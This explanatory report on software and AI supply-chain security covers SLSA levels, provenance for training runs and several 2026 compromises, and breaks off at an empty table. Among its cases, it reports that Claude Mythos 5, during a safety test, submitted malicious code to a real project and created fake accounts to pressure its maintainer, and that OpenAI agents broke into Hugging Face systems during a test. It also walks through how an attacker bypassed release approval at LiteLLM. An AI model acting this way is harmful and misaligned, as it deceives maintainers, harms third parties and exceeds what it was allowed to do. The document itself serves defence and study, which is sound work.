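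Typosquatting means publishing a package under a name that people might type by mistake. Someone who wants the popular library `requests` but types `reqeusts` gets whatever the owner of the misspelled name has published. AI coding assistants can create a similar risk when they suggest a package that doesn't exist, because an attacker can register the invented name.

Dependency confusion exploits the names of private packages. Suppose a firm keeps version 1.2 of a package called `firm-tokenizer` on its own server. An attacker who learns the name publishes version 99 of a package with the same name on a public registry. If the firm's installer searches both the server and the registry and takes the highest version, it installs the attacker's package. Company names can be exploited in a similar way on model hubs. A researcher registered an unverified Hugging Face organisation in a company's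 name, and the company's employees joined it.

All of these tricks exploit weak identity checks, because a familiar name doesn't prove who published something. Careful users can protect themselves by checking the exact name and source. This is much less likely to work when an attacker steals a maintainer's publishing credentials, because the malicious version then appears under the right name and account.

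### How the LiteLLM attacker got a release approved

LiteLLM is an open-source program that lets developers send requests to more than 100 language-model services in one format. Companies often run it as a shared gateway, so one server may hold all their keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. On 21 October 2026 an attacker used the project's release system to publish a malicious version, 1.107.0.

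*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the company's account, traces the attack to a mistake five months earlier. On 27 May, a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform went into a public repository. AI agents used the platform to propose code changes. The team quickly noticed, removed the file from view and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

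On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found an access token for GitHub, the site where LiteLLM keeps its code. The platform only needed permission to propose changes, but the token carried the full rights of the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. GitHub treats such tokens as having already passed two-factor authentication, so it didn't ask for proof of identity, even for sensitive changes.

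The attacker then added scripts to internal repositories. The scripts ran automatically on the build system and collected its secrets, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, found that such scripts had run 11 days before the malicious release, so LiteLLM had a chance to notice them.

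To publish the malware, the attacker tried to make the release system take LiteLLM from a malicious repository. The change needed approval that the attacker couldn't get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the approval requirement and then made the change.

Normally an authorised engineer starts a release, and a special account that works only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week the team had relaxed this rule to get bug fixes out faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang notes that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule anyway, and thinks the attacker used separate accounts to attract less attention.

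KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that the official system then built and signed the malicious version. The malware included `cook.pth`, a type of file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malware ran with every Python program on the computer, even those that never used LiteLLM. (PyTorch models often have the same extension but are a different kind of file.) The malware collected cloud credentials, browser passwords and, from LiteLLM's database, the model providers' keys.

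LiteLLM froze the version on PyPI after an hour and 44 minutes and removed the last of the container images (ready-to-run copies of the program) about an hour later. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded the package about 49,000 times, according to the security company Wiz, cited in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they could use. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

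Identity controls failed first. Review initially worked, but anyone with the owner's token could switch it off, and the release rule counted accounts rather than people. The build system then ran normally on the wrong source code. Consumers could not detect the problem from the digest and signature, because both came from the real release system. The malware reached consumers whose scripts automatically installed the newest version, but not those who had pinned an earlier one.

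This was LiteLLM's second compromise of the year. In March, attackers published malicious versions on PyPI with a token they had stolen through Trivy, another program that LiteLLM depended on. LiteLLM responded by moving its releases to a separate repository, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum. The new repository had stricter approval rules, but they didn't protect it from someone with the owner's token. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August that malicious LiteLLM releases might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

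### Attacks on hubs and maintainers

Malicious uploads can also compromise the hub itself. Hugging Face automatically processes datasets that users upload, and in July 2026 a malicious dataset ran code on one of the machines that process them. It exploited two weaknesses: a dataset loader that ran code supplied with the data, and a configuration file that could inject commands through a template. The intruder obtained cloud credentials from that machine and moved into several internal systems over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

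The intruder was a group of OpenAI's own models, which OpenAI said on 21 July had been taking part in an internal test of hacking ability (SANS Internet Storm Center, *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*). About 700 agents joined the attack and carried out some 17,600 actions, including probes of Hugging Face's software supply chain (Arntz, 2026, *The AI agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face is a warning*).

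The security failure occurred during loading, this time on the hub's own machines, and it put storage at risk. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and verified that its published packages were clean. An intruder who could replace a model on the hub might also be able to replace the digest on its page. A signature made with the producer's own key would still expose the replacement if the consumer had the correct public key and checked the signature.

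Attackers can also try to persuade a maintainer to accept malicious code. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did this during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The model had internet access and ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, from October 2026, the institute says no harm resulted.

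The attack targeted code review. A volunteer who maintains a project alone may be the only person who checks a change, and may check it less carefully when several apparent users ask for it. Weak identity checks let one model apply this pressure by posing as several people. The model didn't need to steal a password or break into the project's systems, because open-source projects invite contributions from strangers.

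## What do the existing levels for ordinary software guarantee?

Attackers tampered with ordinary software long before they turned to models. In one of the best-known cases, discovered in December 2020, attackers broke into the system that SolarWinds, a US maker of network-management software, used to turn its source code into a finished program. They installed an implant that added malicious code during each build. Reviewing the source code would not have revealed the tampering. Checking a digest or signature would not have helped either, because producers create these after the build, when the malicious code is already in the program.

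The levels of SLSA, an OpenSSF project, are meant to give consumers confidence that a program came from the right source code and that nobody changed it on the way. SLSA published its first draft in June 2021. SLSA (2025) announced version 1.2 of the specification in November 2025, and SLSA's *Tracks* still listed it as current in early December 2026.

Version 1.2 has two approved tracks. The Build track runs up to level 3 and the Source track up to level 4. A program can have a high level on one and none on the other, so a level means little without the name of its track.

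### The Build track

The Build track grades how far a consumer can trust the provenance record of a build.

Build level 0 has no requirements. It suits a test version that a developer builds and runs on one laptop.

At Build level 1, the producer follows a consistent process and gives consumers a provenance record, which the build platform generates automatically. The record identifies the finished file by its digest and states who built it, by what process and from what main input. It doesn't need a signature, and SLSA describes this level as "trivial to bypass or forge", so it helps catch mistakes but not attacks. For example, if a maintainer accidentally builds a release from a change that never reached the official repository, a consumer can see this in the record.

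At Build level 2, the build runs on a hosted platform such as GitHub Actions, not on somebody's own computer, and the platform generates and signs the record. This stops people from tampering with the file after the build. In an attack on Codecov, a maker of software-testing tools, the attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage that customers downloaded from. An attacker could invent a level 1 record for such a file, but a level 2 record needs the platform's signature.

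Level 2 gives much weaker protection against someone who can run code inside the build. The platform must have some control against forged records, but the specification sets no minimum strength for it. The aim is to deter people who have something to lose, such as employees who could be fired.

Build level 3 requires a hardened platform. The producer's build steps can't access the signing key, and the platform generates or verifies everything in the provenance record except the digest of the finished file. Each build also gets a fresh environment that other builds can't influence. Without this isolation, an attacker could run a build that replaces `make`, a common build tool, with a malicious version and leaves it on the machine. The next legitimate build would use the malicious tool, but its provenance record would list only legitimate inputs.

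Caches (stores of partly finished work that speed up later builds) create a similar risk. An attacker could compile the login-checking code with a setting that makes every check succeed, then leave the result in the cache for a legitimate build to use. At level 3, a build must produce the same output whether or not it uses the cache.

Consumers check a signature and a record at both level 2 and level 3, and only the platform that produced them differs. A Build level is therefore assigned to a single file but mostly measures the platform that built it. Each consumer keeps a list of recognised platforms and the highest level it trusts each one to provide. A cautious consumer may trust a platform only to level 2 even if its operator claims level 3, so the same file can have different levels for different consumers.

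The specification suggests questions to help consumers decide whether to trust a build platform, such as roughly how many employees could influence a build and how often the operator replaces its keys. The operator can publish its own answers or hire an outside auditor, in which case the evidence can stay private. Anyone can repeat the check on the file, but trust in the platform comes partly from a questionnaire, as it did for the Air Force's contractors in 1987.

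Build level 3 might not have stopped the SolarWinds attack. According to the specification, higher levels only make it harder for an attacker to forge provenance and to stay on the platform. An implant on one build machine wouldn't survive if every build started from a clean environment. But level 3 doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the platform itself. That attacker could add malicious code to every build and sign records that look normal.

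### What is in a provenance record?

Suppose the example firm uses a hosted platform to build version 1.3 of `firm-tokenizer`, its private package. In SLSA's recommended format, the provenance record has these fields:

| Field | Content in this example |
| --- | --- |
| `subject` | The name and digest of the finished package |
| `predicateType` | The format of the record: SLSA provenance, version 1 |
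| `buildType` | The kind of build, which determines how to read the parameters |
| `externalParameters` | Whatever the person who started the build could choose: the firm's repository, the tag "v1.3" and the release script |
| `internalParameters` | Settings that the platform chose (optional) |
| `resolvedDependencies` | The exact revision of the code behind the tag and, ideally, everything else the build downloaded |
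| `builder.id` | The build platform |
| `metadata` | An identifier for the run, with its start and finish times (optional) |
| `byproducts` | Logs and other files that might help an investigation (optional) |

The consumer's software first verifies the signature to check that the record is genuine, and compares the digest in `subject` with the downloaded package's digest to check that the record belongs to this file. It also confirms the format, then looks up the platform and signing key in the consumer's list to find the Build level.

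Next, the software checks that the platform, repository, build type and external parameters in the record match what the consumer expects for this package. It should also reject any external parameter it doesn't recognise, because an unexpected setting could change how the program behaves.

This comparison is essential because attackers can use good build platforms too. The attacker's version 99 of `firm-tokenizer`, from the dependency confusion example, could have a valid Build level 3 record that correctly names the attacker's repository as the source. A consumer who checked only the level would install that version.

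A consumer can take the expected values from the first version it sees and investigate if a later record is different, or the producer can publish them. In the Go programming language, a package's name is the address of its repository, so the consumer knows from the name which source to expect. A registry can run the whole check when someone uploads a package, which protects all its users, but consumers need to check for themselves to be protected against a compromised registry. A trusted party can also do the check once and sign a short summary of the result, which saves others the work and lets a company keep the details of its build private.

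Even at Build level 3, the list of dependencies doesn't have to be complete. The LiteLLM attacker tried to make the official release system take the program's code from a malicious repository. If a release script downloads code partway through a build, the external parameters can look normal, and a malicious repository would appear only in `resolvedDependencies`, if at all. Build level 3 guarantees that a build runs without interference, but it doesn't prevent a producer from running an unsafe build.

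### The Source track

The Build track can connect a program to its source code, but that helps little if someone has put malicious code in the source. The Source track, new in version 1.2, grades how each revision was created. A revision is a snapshot of all the files in a repository. The site that hosts the repository issues a signed summary with the revision's level, and a revision without a summary has level 0.

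Source level 1 requires a version control system such as Git, which gives every revision a permanent identifier. This lets people specify exactly which code they reviewed or used, but it doesn't stop an attacker.

At Source level 2, the hosting site preserves the history of the code and records who made each change and when, so an attacker who adds malicious code and publishes a release from it can't then erase the change. Level 2 also prevents anyone from moving a label such as "release 1.2" to different code after people have started to rely on it.

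At Source level 3, the organisation chooses additional rules, such as requiring every change to pass certain tests. The hosting site enforces these rules and records them for each revision. If somebody switches a rule off and adds a revision, the rule no longer counts as continuously enforced, and the site has to restart the count from a later revision.

At Source level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change before it enters a protected branch (a line of development such as the one used for releases). One malicious employee, or an attacker with one stolen account, can't change the code alone. The review must cover the final version, so nobody can get a harmless change approved and then edit it. A project with only one maintainer can't reach this level.

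To check a Source level, a consumer confirms that the summary comes from a trusted hosting site and names the right repository, revision and branch. The specification's list of levels that a summary may contain stops at Source level 3, even though the track has a level 4.

The LiteLLM attacker switched off the approval requirement. A hosting site that followed the Source track could not then have certified the changed revision at level 4, so a consumer who required level 4 would have rejected it. But the attacker also had tokens from two engineers and could have approved a change under both names. The specification makes producers responsible for ensuring that nobody controls more than one reviewing account. A ban on access tokens that work for whoever holds them is only an idea for a future version.

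Reviewers can also fail to notice a problem. SLSA lists three threats it doesn't currently address: reviewers who approve changes without reading them, trusted people who collude, and malicious changes that look harmless. Source level 4 still makes persuasion harder, because a stranger's change needs approval from two trusted people. Fake accounts like those Claude Mythos 5 created to pressure a maintainer would have to persuade both.

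### Why did one scale become several tracks?

The 2021 draft of SLSA, version 0.1, had a single scale from 1 to 4. Each level combined requirements for the source, the build, the provenance record and general security, and a project had to meet all of them. Level 3, for example, required isolated builds, verified identities for whoever changed the source, and a change history that the hosting site would keep for at least 18 months. A project with an excellent build system could not get past level 2 if its history might be deleted sooner.

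SLSA (2023) called this arrangement "cumbersome" because a project got no credit for progress in one area until it had caught up in the others. Version 1.0, released in April 2023, therefore split the levels into separate tracks. Its Build levels 1 to 3 roughly match the old levels 1 to 3 without the source requirements, which returned in more detail as the Source track in 2025. Version 1.0 also explained how to verify provenance. The first draft had covered only how to produce it, although most of the threats it targeted are stopped only when somebody checks the provenance.

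The old SLSA level 4 required two people to review every change. It also required a hermetic build, in which the producer declares every input in advance and the build has no network access. This guaranteed a complete list of dependencies. Level 4 also asked for a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who repeats the build with the same inputs gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Producers who couldn't achieve this were allowed to explain why.

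Source level 4 now requires two-person review, but no current level requires hermetic or reproducible builds. Version 1.2 mentions both as possible requirements for a future Build level 4. By late November 2026, the working draft of SLSA's *Future directions* no longer included that idea and discussed only a possible track for how platform operators run their systems.

Reproducible builds are a strong defence against attacks like the one on SolarWinds. If several independent platforms build the same source and one has an implant, its file won't match the others. Producers can use this method to meet the Build levels, but SLSA gives several reasons for not requiring it. Rebuilding malicious source code produces the same malicious program. One attack may compromise every platform that runs the same software. Some builds are hard to make reproducible, and a company with secret source code would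 have to share it or pay for several separate build systems. These are reasonable objections to a universal rule, but the highest Build level still lets a consumer rely on a single platform, and that reliance failed at SolarWinds.

The old level numbers are also still in use. Google announced "level 3" support for Cloud Build in 2022, when the term still referred to the draft scale. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (May 2026) still describes a scale that ends at level 4, with hermetic builds and two-party review. A buyer who sees a SLSA level in a contract should ask which version and track it refers to.

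### Draft levels for build machines and dependencies

SLSA has two more tracks in draft, so their requirements may change and a producer can't yet claim an approved level on either.

SLSA's draft *Build Environment track* would let consumers place less trust in a build platform. Platforms usually start each build from an image, a template that contains the operating system and tools. At level 1, the image has its own signed provenance, and the platform verifies that provenance before using the image. This detects tampering that occurs while the image is on its way to the platform.

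At level 2, the computer that will run the build takes digests of its startup software, and the platform compares them with published values before sending the computer any work. This helps against an attacker with a platform administrator's stolen credentials. Level 3 uses processor features to encrypt the computer's memory and sign the digests, which protects the build even if someone compromises the cloud provider's software. The track doesn't cover physical attacks on the hardware or malicious software that the image's producer included.

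A SLSA level covers one artifact but not its dependencies, so a program at Build level 3 can contain libraries at level 0. This was a practical choice, because if every dependency had to meet the same level, a single producer far up the supply chain could keep everyone who depends on its software from reaching that level.

SLSA's *Dependency Track* instead grades how an organisation brings outside libraries into its builds:

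- **Level 1, Inventoried.** The organisation has a record of every library's name, version and digest. Nobody has to sign the record.
- **Level 2, Controlled.** Builds get all their libraries through one gateway, including the libraries that other libraries need. The gateway verifies each file, checks the publisher's signature if there is one, and signs the record.
- **Level 3, Screened.** Network rules block every other route. A malicious library can't reach the gateway's signing key or interfere with the records of other libraries.

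Protecting the signing key is a response to Shai Hulud, a series of attacks on npm in which installation scripts stole passwords and access tokens.

The draft is inconsistent about screening. Its summary table requires a malware check, a list of banned packages and a minimum age for new versions at level 3. The detailed text leaves these choices to the organisation, which only has to record the policies it applies. Under the detailed text, an organisation could therefore reach level 3 without any waiting period. A seven-day wait, one of the draft's examples, would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM release, which was on PyPI for less than two hours.

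### Levels for organisations that use open-source code

The Dependency track draws on the Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework (S2C2F), which Microsoft started and OpenSSF now hosts. S2C2F has 25 requirements across four levels and grades how an organisation consumes open-source code. The table lists some of the requirements and their place in SLSA's draft.

| S2C2F level | Examples of requirements | Place in SLSA's draft |
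| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Keep an inventory of open-source components | Dependency level 1 |
| 1 | Bring packages in through a controlled route | Dependency level 2 |
| 1 | Be able to update vulnerable components by hand | None |
| 2 | Verify the integrity of each package | Dependency level 2 |
| 2 | Have a plan for responding to incidents | None |
| 3 | Block packages that arrive by any other route | Dependency level 3 |
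| 3 | Analyse the security of components before problems appear | None |
| 4 | Rebuild components on a trusted system and sign them | Postponed |
| 4 | Be able to fix a flaw privately and send the fix to the original project | None |

SLSA adopted only six of the 25 requirements. It set aside many of the others because they describe what an organisation does or can do, which leaves no evidence attached to a particular file. For example, an incident plan could be the most useful thing a firm has on the day of an attack, but a consumer cannot verify it by inspecting a package.

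The example firm could therefore reach Build level 3 for its software and still have a low S2C2F level, because it does not know which of its libraries contain known flaws.

S2C2F level 4 offers protection that the approved SLSA tracks don't. A firm that rebuilds a library from the official source no longer depends on the original project's build system. This would probably have protected the firm from the malicious LiteLLM release, provided the official source was still clean. But rebuilding every component is expensive, and it reproduces any malicious code already in the source.

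### How many projects use SLSA?

Free tools for producing Build level 3 provenance on GitHub Actions have been available since 2022, and npm began accepting provenance at Build level 2 in 2023, according to SLSA. Even so, the draft of SLSA's *Dependency Track* says that most open-source projects don't yet publish Build and Source attestations, though it gives no percentage.

In a 2024 study of why SLSA was difficult to adopt, Tamanna and colleagues analysed more than 1,500 GitHub issues and community discussions about implementing it. *Enhancing Software Supply Chain Security Through STRIDE-Based Threat Modelling of CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) summarises the main obstacles they found as missing support in tools, ambiguous specifications and organisations' reluctance to change. People usually open an issue when something has gone wrong, so the study is good evidence of the kinds of problem projects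 face but not of how many projects succeed. It also predates the Source track, and some of the problems may have been fixed since.

*Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports on interviews with 17 experienced security practitioners about Sigstore, a software-signing system that many provenance tools use. The practitioners found Sigstore easier than managing long-lived keys themselves, but they had trouble fitting it into their existing systems and worried about privacy.

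Newer research doesn't supply an adoption rate either. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) examined 30 GitHub repositories, but the researchers chose half of them because their documentation mentioned attestations or SLSA tools. One repository had attestations for its finished programs but none for the file that listed their checksums, so a project counted as an adopter may still release some files without attestations.

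## Can a training run be graded like a software build?

In October 2023 Google's security team proposed applying SLSA to machine learning by treating training as a build. A training run turns data, code and often an existing model into weights, much as a software build turns source code and libraries into a program. On this view, the datasets and the base model are dependencies of the build. "We don't need special ML extensions for SLSA," the team wrote, though it added that SLSA needed more work on how to describe datasets and pretrained models.

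The team's main reason was that inspecting a model isn't enough to rule out hidden bad behaviour, so a consumer needs to know how the producer made it. With good records, a producer that learns of a serious flaw in one version of PyTorch could also retrain only the models trained with that version.

*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a longer paper from Google, defines a build as any step that turns input artifacts and parameters into output artifacts. Under this definition, cleaning a dataset and quantising a model are both builds. The example firm carries out at least two builds, fine-tuning and quantisation, and each needs its own provenance record. The fine-tuned weights are the output of the first and a dependency of the second.

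### The provenance record of a training run

SLSA's definitions of the provenance fields are general enough to cover training. The table applies them to the firm's fine-tuning run.

| Field | In a software build | In the firm's fine-tuning run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `subject` | The finished package and its digest | The weights, tokenizer and configuration, with their digests |
| `buildType` | The kind of build | The kind of training, such as fine-tuning with a particular workflow |
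| `externalParameters` | The repository, version and release script | The training script, the chosen dataset and base model, the learning rate and the data mixture |
| `internalParameters` | Settings chosen by the platform | The type and number of processors, if the platform chose them |
| `resolvedDependencies` | The exact source code and libraries | Digests of the dataset, base model and libraries, and the exact revision of the script |
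| `builder.id` | The build platform | The training platform, including the people and hardware behind it |
| `metadata` | Run identifier, start and finish times | The same |
| `byproducts` | Build logs | Training logs and perhaps a few checkpoints |

A training run may have hundreds of external parameters, and checking them all would be tedious for a consumer. SLSA recommends keeping such settings in a file next to the source code, so that a consumer who verifies the code's revision also verifies the settings.

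A public demonstration, *SLSA for Models*, generates these records for a small image classifier. It trains the classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 60,000 small images, using GitHub Actions or Google's cloud. The user picks one of six file formats and starts the workflow. In the GitHub version, described in Sigstore's *SLSA for Models in GitHub Actions*, the user gets two archives, one with the model and one with its provenance. A tool designed for Build level 3 generates the provenance. Before loading the model, a consumer can run a program to check the provenance, much as they would for any other software.

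The sample output from this check lists the builder and the exact code revision, but no dataset. If the training script had downloaded a poisoned copy of the training images, the model would still have passed. A model file that passes may also be unsafe to open, because one of the six format choices is PyTorch's default, which can contain pickle data.

The project leaves three things to future work: runs that take several hours, models stored as a directory of files, and accelerators (processors such as GPUs that nearly all large training runs need). It therefore shows that a training run can be graded like a software build, but only for a model small enough to build like an ordinary program.

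### Long runs on many machines

Google's internal system, Binary Authorization for Borg, lets only authorised programs run on the company's servers. Google turned the system's rules into SLSA in 2021, and by 2024 it was extending signed provenance to its own models. Each provenance record ties a model to the service account (an account for a program, not a person) that trained it, so an employee can't overwrite the weights unnoticed.

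Even so, Chaudhuri and colleagues found the higher Build levels "particularly challenging" for models. A hosted software build follows a script on one platform, whereas training often consists of improvised steps across several systems that nobody records in one place. Chuvakin repeated this point for Google Cloud's customers 18 months later in *Same same but also different* (2025).

Because restarting a long run is expensive, many training libraries let engineers add data or code while it is in progress. This conflicts with Build level 3, which requires the external parameters to be complete, meaning that nobody outside the platform can influence the build in any other way. A training platform would have to forbid such additions or record every one.

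When a machine fails, the training run resumes from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, so an attacker who replaces that checkpoint can change the model without touching the data or the script. Google's signing library can sign every checkpoint, but doesn't by default because signing such large files causes delays.

One solution is to divide the run into smaller builds. Participants at an industry meeting summarised in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) suggested attestations for individual training steps. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a project that further trained the DeepSeek-V4 models, the pipeline wrote a manifest at each of five broader stages: continued pretraining, fine-tuning, file conversion, deployment and evaluation. One copy of each manifest went into a central registry and another stayed with the files it described, so anyone who received the weights could trace their history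 without access to the registry.

Somebody still has to collect the information. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three methods:

- **Logging in the libraries** that read datasets and save checkpoints. This misses data that enters by any other route.
- **Searching storage logs**, which cover every file access. It is often hard to work out which dataset or model a low-level entry refers to.
- **Running the job in a sandbox** that blocks every input and output not on a declared list. The whole organisation has to agree to run its jobs this way.

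Only the sandbox would stop an engineer from using undeclared data. The other two methods could at best reveal that use afterwards. Google was still exploring storage logs because isolating a whole training run seemed difficult and costly.

### Identical runs, different weights

Reproducible builds are much harder in training than in ordinary software. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1000, because rounding removes each 4, whereas 1000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1010. Processors working in parallel may add their results in a different order each time, and the small differences grow during a run.

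Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) conclude in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that checking a model's digest doesn't show whether the procedure in its attestation produced it. This is also true of any program that nobody has rebuilt. The current Build levels don't require reproducible builds for software either, so a training run that can't be reproduced misses only an optional check. Few consumers could afford to repeat a large training run anyway. Format conversion usually gives identical results, so other people can check that step by repeating it.

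Cesarano and Monperrus also argue that SLSA cannot represent a model's ancestry, which may involve several parent models and organisations. This seems too strong for a single run, because `resolvedDependencies` can list any number of models and datasets. The objection is more convincing for a model's full ancestry. The firm's record can identify the base model by its digest, but the Build level of the firm's run does not guarantee anything about how the laboratory trained that model.

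### How precisely should a record identify the data?

A provenance record could give only a dataset's name and address, or cover every example in the dataset. Chaudhuri and colleagues left this choice open in 2024, and Chuvakin still described it as a question in October 2025.

A dataset's name is weak evidence of its contents, since people often clean, copy or extend a dataset without giving it a new version number. A single digest of the whole dataset identifies its exact contents, but a consumer can't use it to check whether a particular document was included. A Merkle tree makes both possible. The producer computes a digest of each example, then a digest of each pair of digests, and continues pairing until only one digest, the root, remains. The provenance record needs to contain only the root.

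To prove that a document is among *n* examples, the producer supplies about log₂ *n* other digests, and the consumer uses them to recompute the root. For a million examples, the proof is 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The producer has to store the tree, and the digests of the examples alone take 32 megabytes.

Suppose an investigator identifies 250 poisoned web pages. A producer could use the dataset's name alone to find every model trained on it, and could use the tree to check whether the poisoned pages remained after filtering. But if a cleaning program had removed one space from a page, the investigator's copy would no longer match. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore recommend treating each cleaned version as a new dataset, with its own provenance linked to the original. They were also considering Croissant, a standard format for describing datasets, to ensure that everyone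 computes the same digest from the same data.

The root is useful for private data too. The firm could publish it without revealing anything about the data, then later show the examples to an auditor, who could confirm that the firm hadn't swapped the dataset in the meantime. The root doesn't suit data that has no fixed version, such as search logs that grow continuously.

SLSA's *dependency provenance*, a draft format for software packages, could be adapted for datasets. It is part of the draft Dependency track and can include scan results. It marks a signature "unavailable" if the publisher never provided one, so the firm could accurately describe the dataset it bought even if the seller hadn't signed it. A talk at SciPy (2025), a scientific computing conference, presented a plan to extend OpenSSF's model-signing format to datasets, so that an engineer could look up which models were trained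 on a poisoned dataset.

### Labels that people write

A second person can review each change to software code, but training datasets are often too large for anyone to review after every change. Labelling also adds human judgement that no build platform controls. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, the labels depend on the instructions, the pool of labellers and the rules for settling disagreements.

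A labelling job could still count as a build, with the instructions as a parameter and the labelled file as the output. A consumer could then check which contractor did the work and which instructions applied, but not whether a labeller was careless or had taken a bribe. Build level 3 protects a process from outside interference, and there is no obvious equivalent for a labeller's judgment.

Some labels don't exist when the run begins. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate answers from a partly trained model, and their ratings guide the rest of the training. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend including this process in the provenance, so that if a rater is later found to be malicious, the producer can find the affected models. The platform would have to add the ratings to the record during the run.

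### Signed records from trusted hardware

A consumer who relies on a platform's signature also has to trust the people who run the platform. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) reduces the need for this trust by running the training inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. Such an environment relies on the same kind of processor features as level 3 of SLSA's draft Build Environment track.

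Atlas computes a digest of each pipeline stage's inputs and outputs. When a stage ends, it signs a record of the inputs, outputs and software with a key generated inside the protected environment. Each record also contains the digests of the records for its inputs, which links the stages into a chain. The records go into a public log that allows additions but no deletions.

A verifier first checks the signatures and compares the artifacts' digests with known good values. It then checks the hardware's evidence that the right software ran, and finally follows the chain back as far as the consumer's policy requires.

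Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel tested a prototype on two fine-tuning jobs, one for the small language model BERT and one for a model that ranks search results. In preliminary tests, the system added less than 8% overhead to training, mostly from generating the records. The prototype doesn't support training across several machines, and its hardware evidence doesn't yet extend to accelerators, so the figure is a poor guide to the overhead for a large model.

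Newer hardware extends the protection to GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with and without it on one computer with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Protection slowed training by 10% to 13%, entirely because the GPUs had to encrypt the data they sent one another. It slowed finished models by only about 1% to 3% when the software was set up well. If the training figure held for a 30-day run, protection would add roughly three to four and a half days. Asad and Grunseid didn't test traffic between computers, so the slowdown could be larger for runs on many computers. They also left out the overhead of starting the protected environment and producing its attestations, and didn't test whether the protection resists attack.

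The draft Build Environment track requires hardware evidence only about the start of a build. SLSA may later add a level 4 for hardware checks during the build, which would matter more for a training run that lasts weeks than for a program that compiles in ten minutes.

### Gates that refuse unverified models

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic gate that an artifact must pass before an organisation trains with it, fine-tunes it or deploys it. The gate checks for signed claims tied to the artifact's digest. Claims about training cover the data, the code, the software environment, the training settings, the hardware, and the run's times, logs and outputs. Claims about the release include the file format, any embedded code and security scan results.

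The gate can allow the artifact, block it, or quarantine it until a person reviews it. In one example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate scans the files, quarantines the model and records what is missing. The team can then convert the model to a safe format or ask the producer for a signature. If the team opens the model in a sandbox and it tries to contact an unknown server, the gate blocks it.

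*Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a position paper and has no results yet. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how long the gate takes, how many threats trigger at least one rule, and how often it stops harmless models. How often it stops harmless models may decide whether the gate is practical, because if few producers publish signed training claims, a strict gate will quarantine most of what people want to download, and staff will get used to making exceptions. Tan and colleagues also concede that such checks can't fully detect backdoors.

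A gate can also go wrong by accepting old evidence. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) describes a "fail-closed" gate, which refuses a release when the evidence is inadequate. Each signed test result is tied to the digests of its inputs, the policy that applied and the setting in which the model will run. If one input is left out, someone can change it and the gate may still accept the old result, even though that result came from a different computation.

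### Mathematical proof of a fine-tuning run

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses such proofs to show that a producer started from a public model and followed a declared training program on a particular dataset.

The producer commits to the dataset by publishing a digest from a structure such as a Merkle tree. It then proves, for each training step, that the update to the weights followed from the declared examples and settings. The system combines these into a single proof for the whole run. It can also enforce quotas, such as a 5% limit on examples from forums. A consumer doesn't have to repeat the run, so it doesn't matter that a second attempt would give slightly different weights.

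The method covers only fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Proving one step took between 16.8 and 31.2 seconds, so proving a run of 1,000 steps one at a time would take about 4.7 to 8.7 hours. The final proof was 4 to 6 megabytes, and a consumer could check it in under 200 milliseconds. The proof system needs simplified arithmetic, which made the model slightly worse at predicting text, with perplexity 2% to 3% higher.

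This overhead looks acceptable for the example firm's fine-tuning run, but that doesn't mean anyone could prove the training of a large model from scratch, which involves far more steps and changes every weight. A valid proof also doesn't establish that the starting model or the training data is safe. If the public base model had a backdoor, or the dataset contained poisoned examples, an honest producer could generate a valid proof without knowing about either.

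### What could the Build levels mean for training?

SLSA has not adopted a track for AI. SLSA's *current activities* covers only the Build Environment and Dependency tracks, and SLSA's ideas for later versions don't include an AI track. In *Proposal*, a GitHub user, razashariff, suggested levels 0 to 3 for AI agents, but these are not part of the specification. The highest level would require Build level 3 provenance for an agent's code, tools, model and configuration. In October 2026 the programme for an OpenSSF conference still described AI models as "outside established provenance frameworks such as SLSA" (OpenSSF, 2026).

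The table below is therefore one possible reading of the existing Build levels, and no producer can claim to meet it as a standard.

| Build level | What it could require of a training run | What it would help to catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
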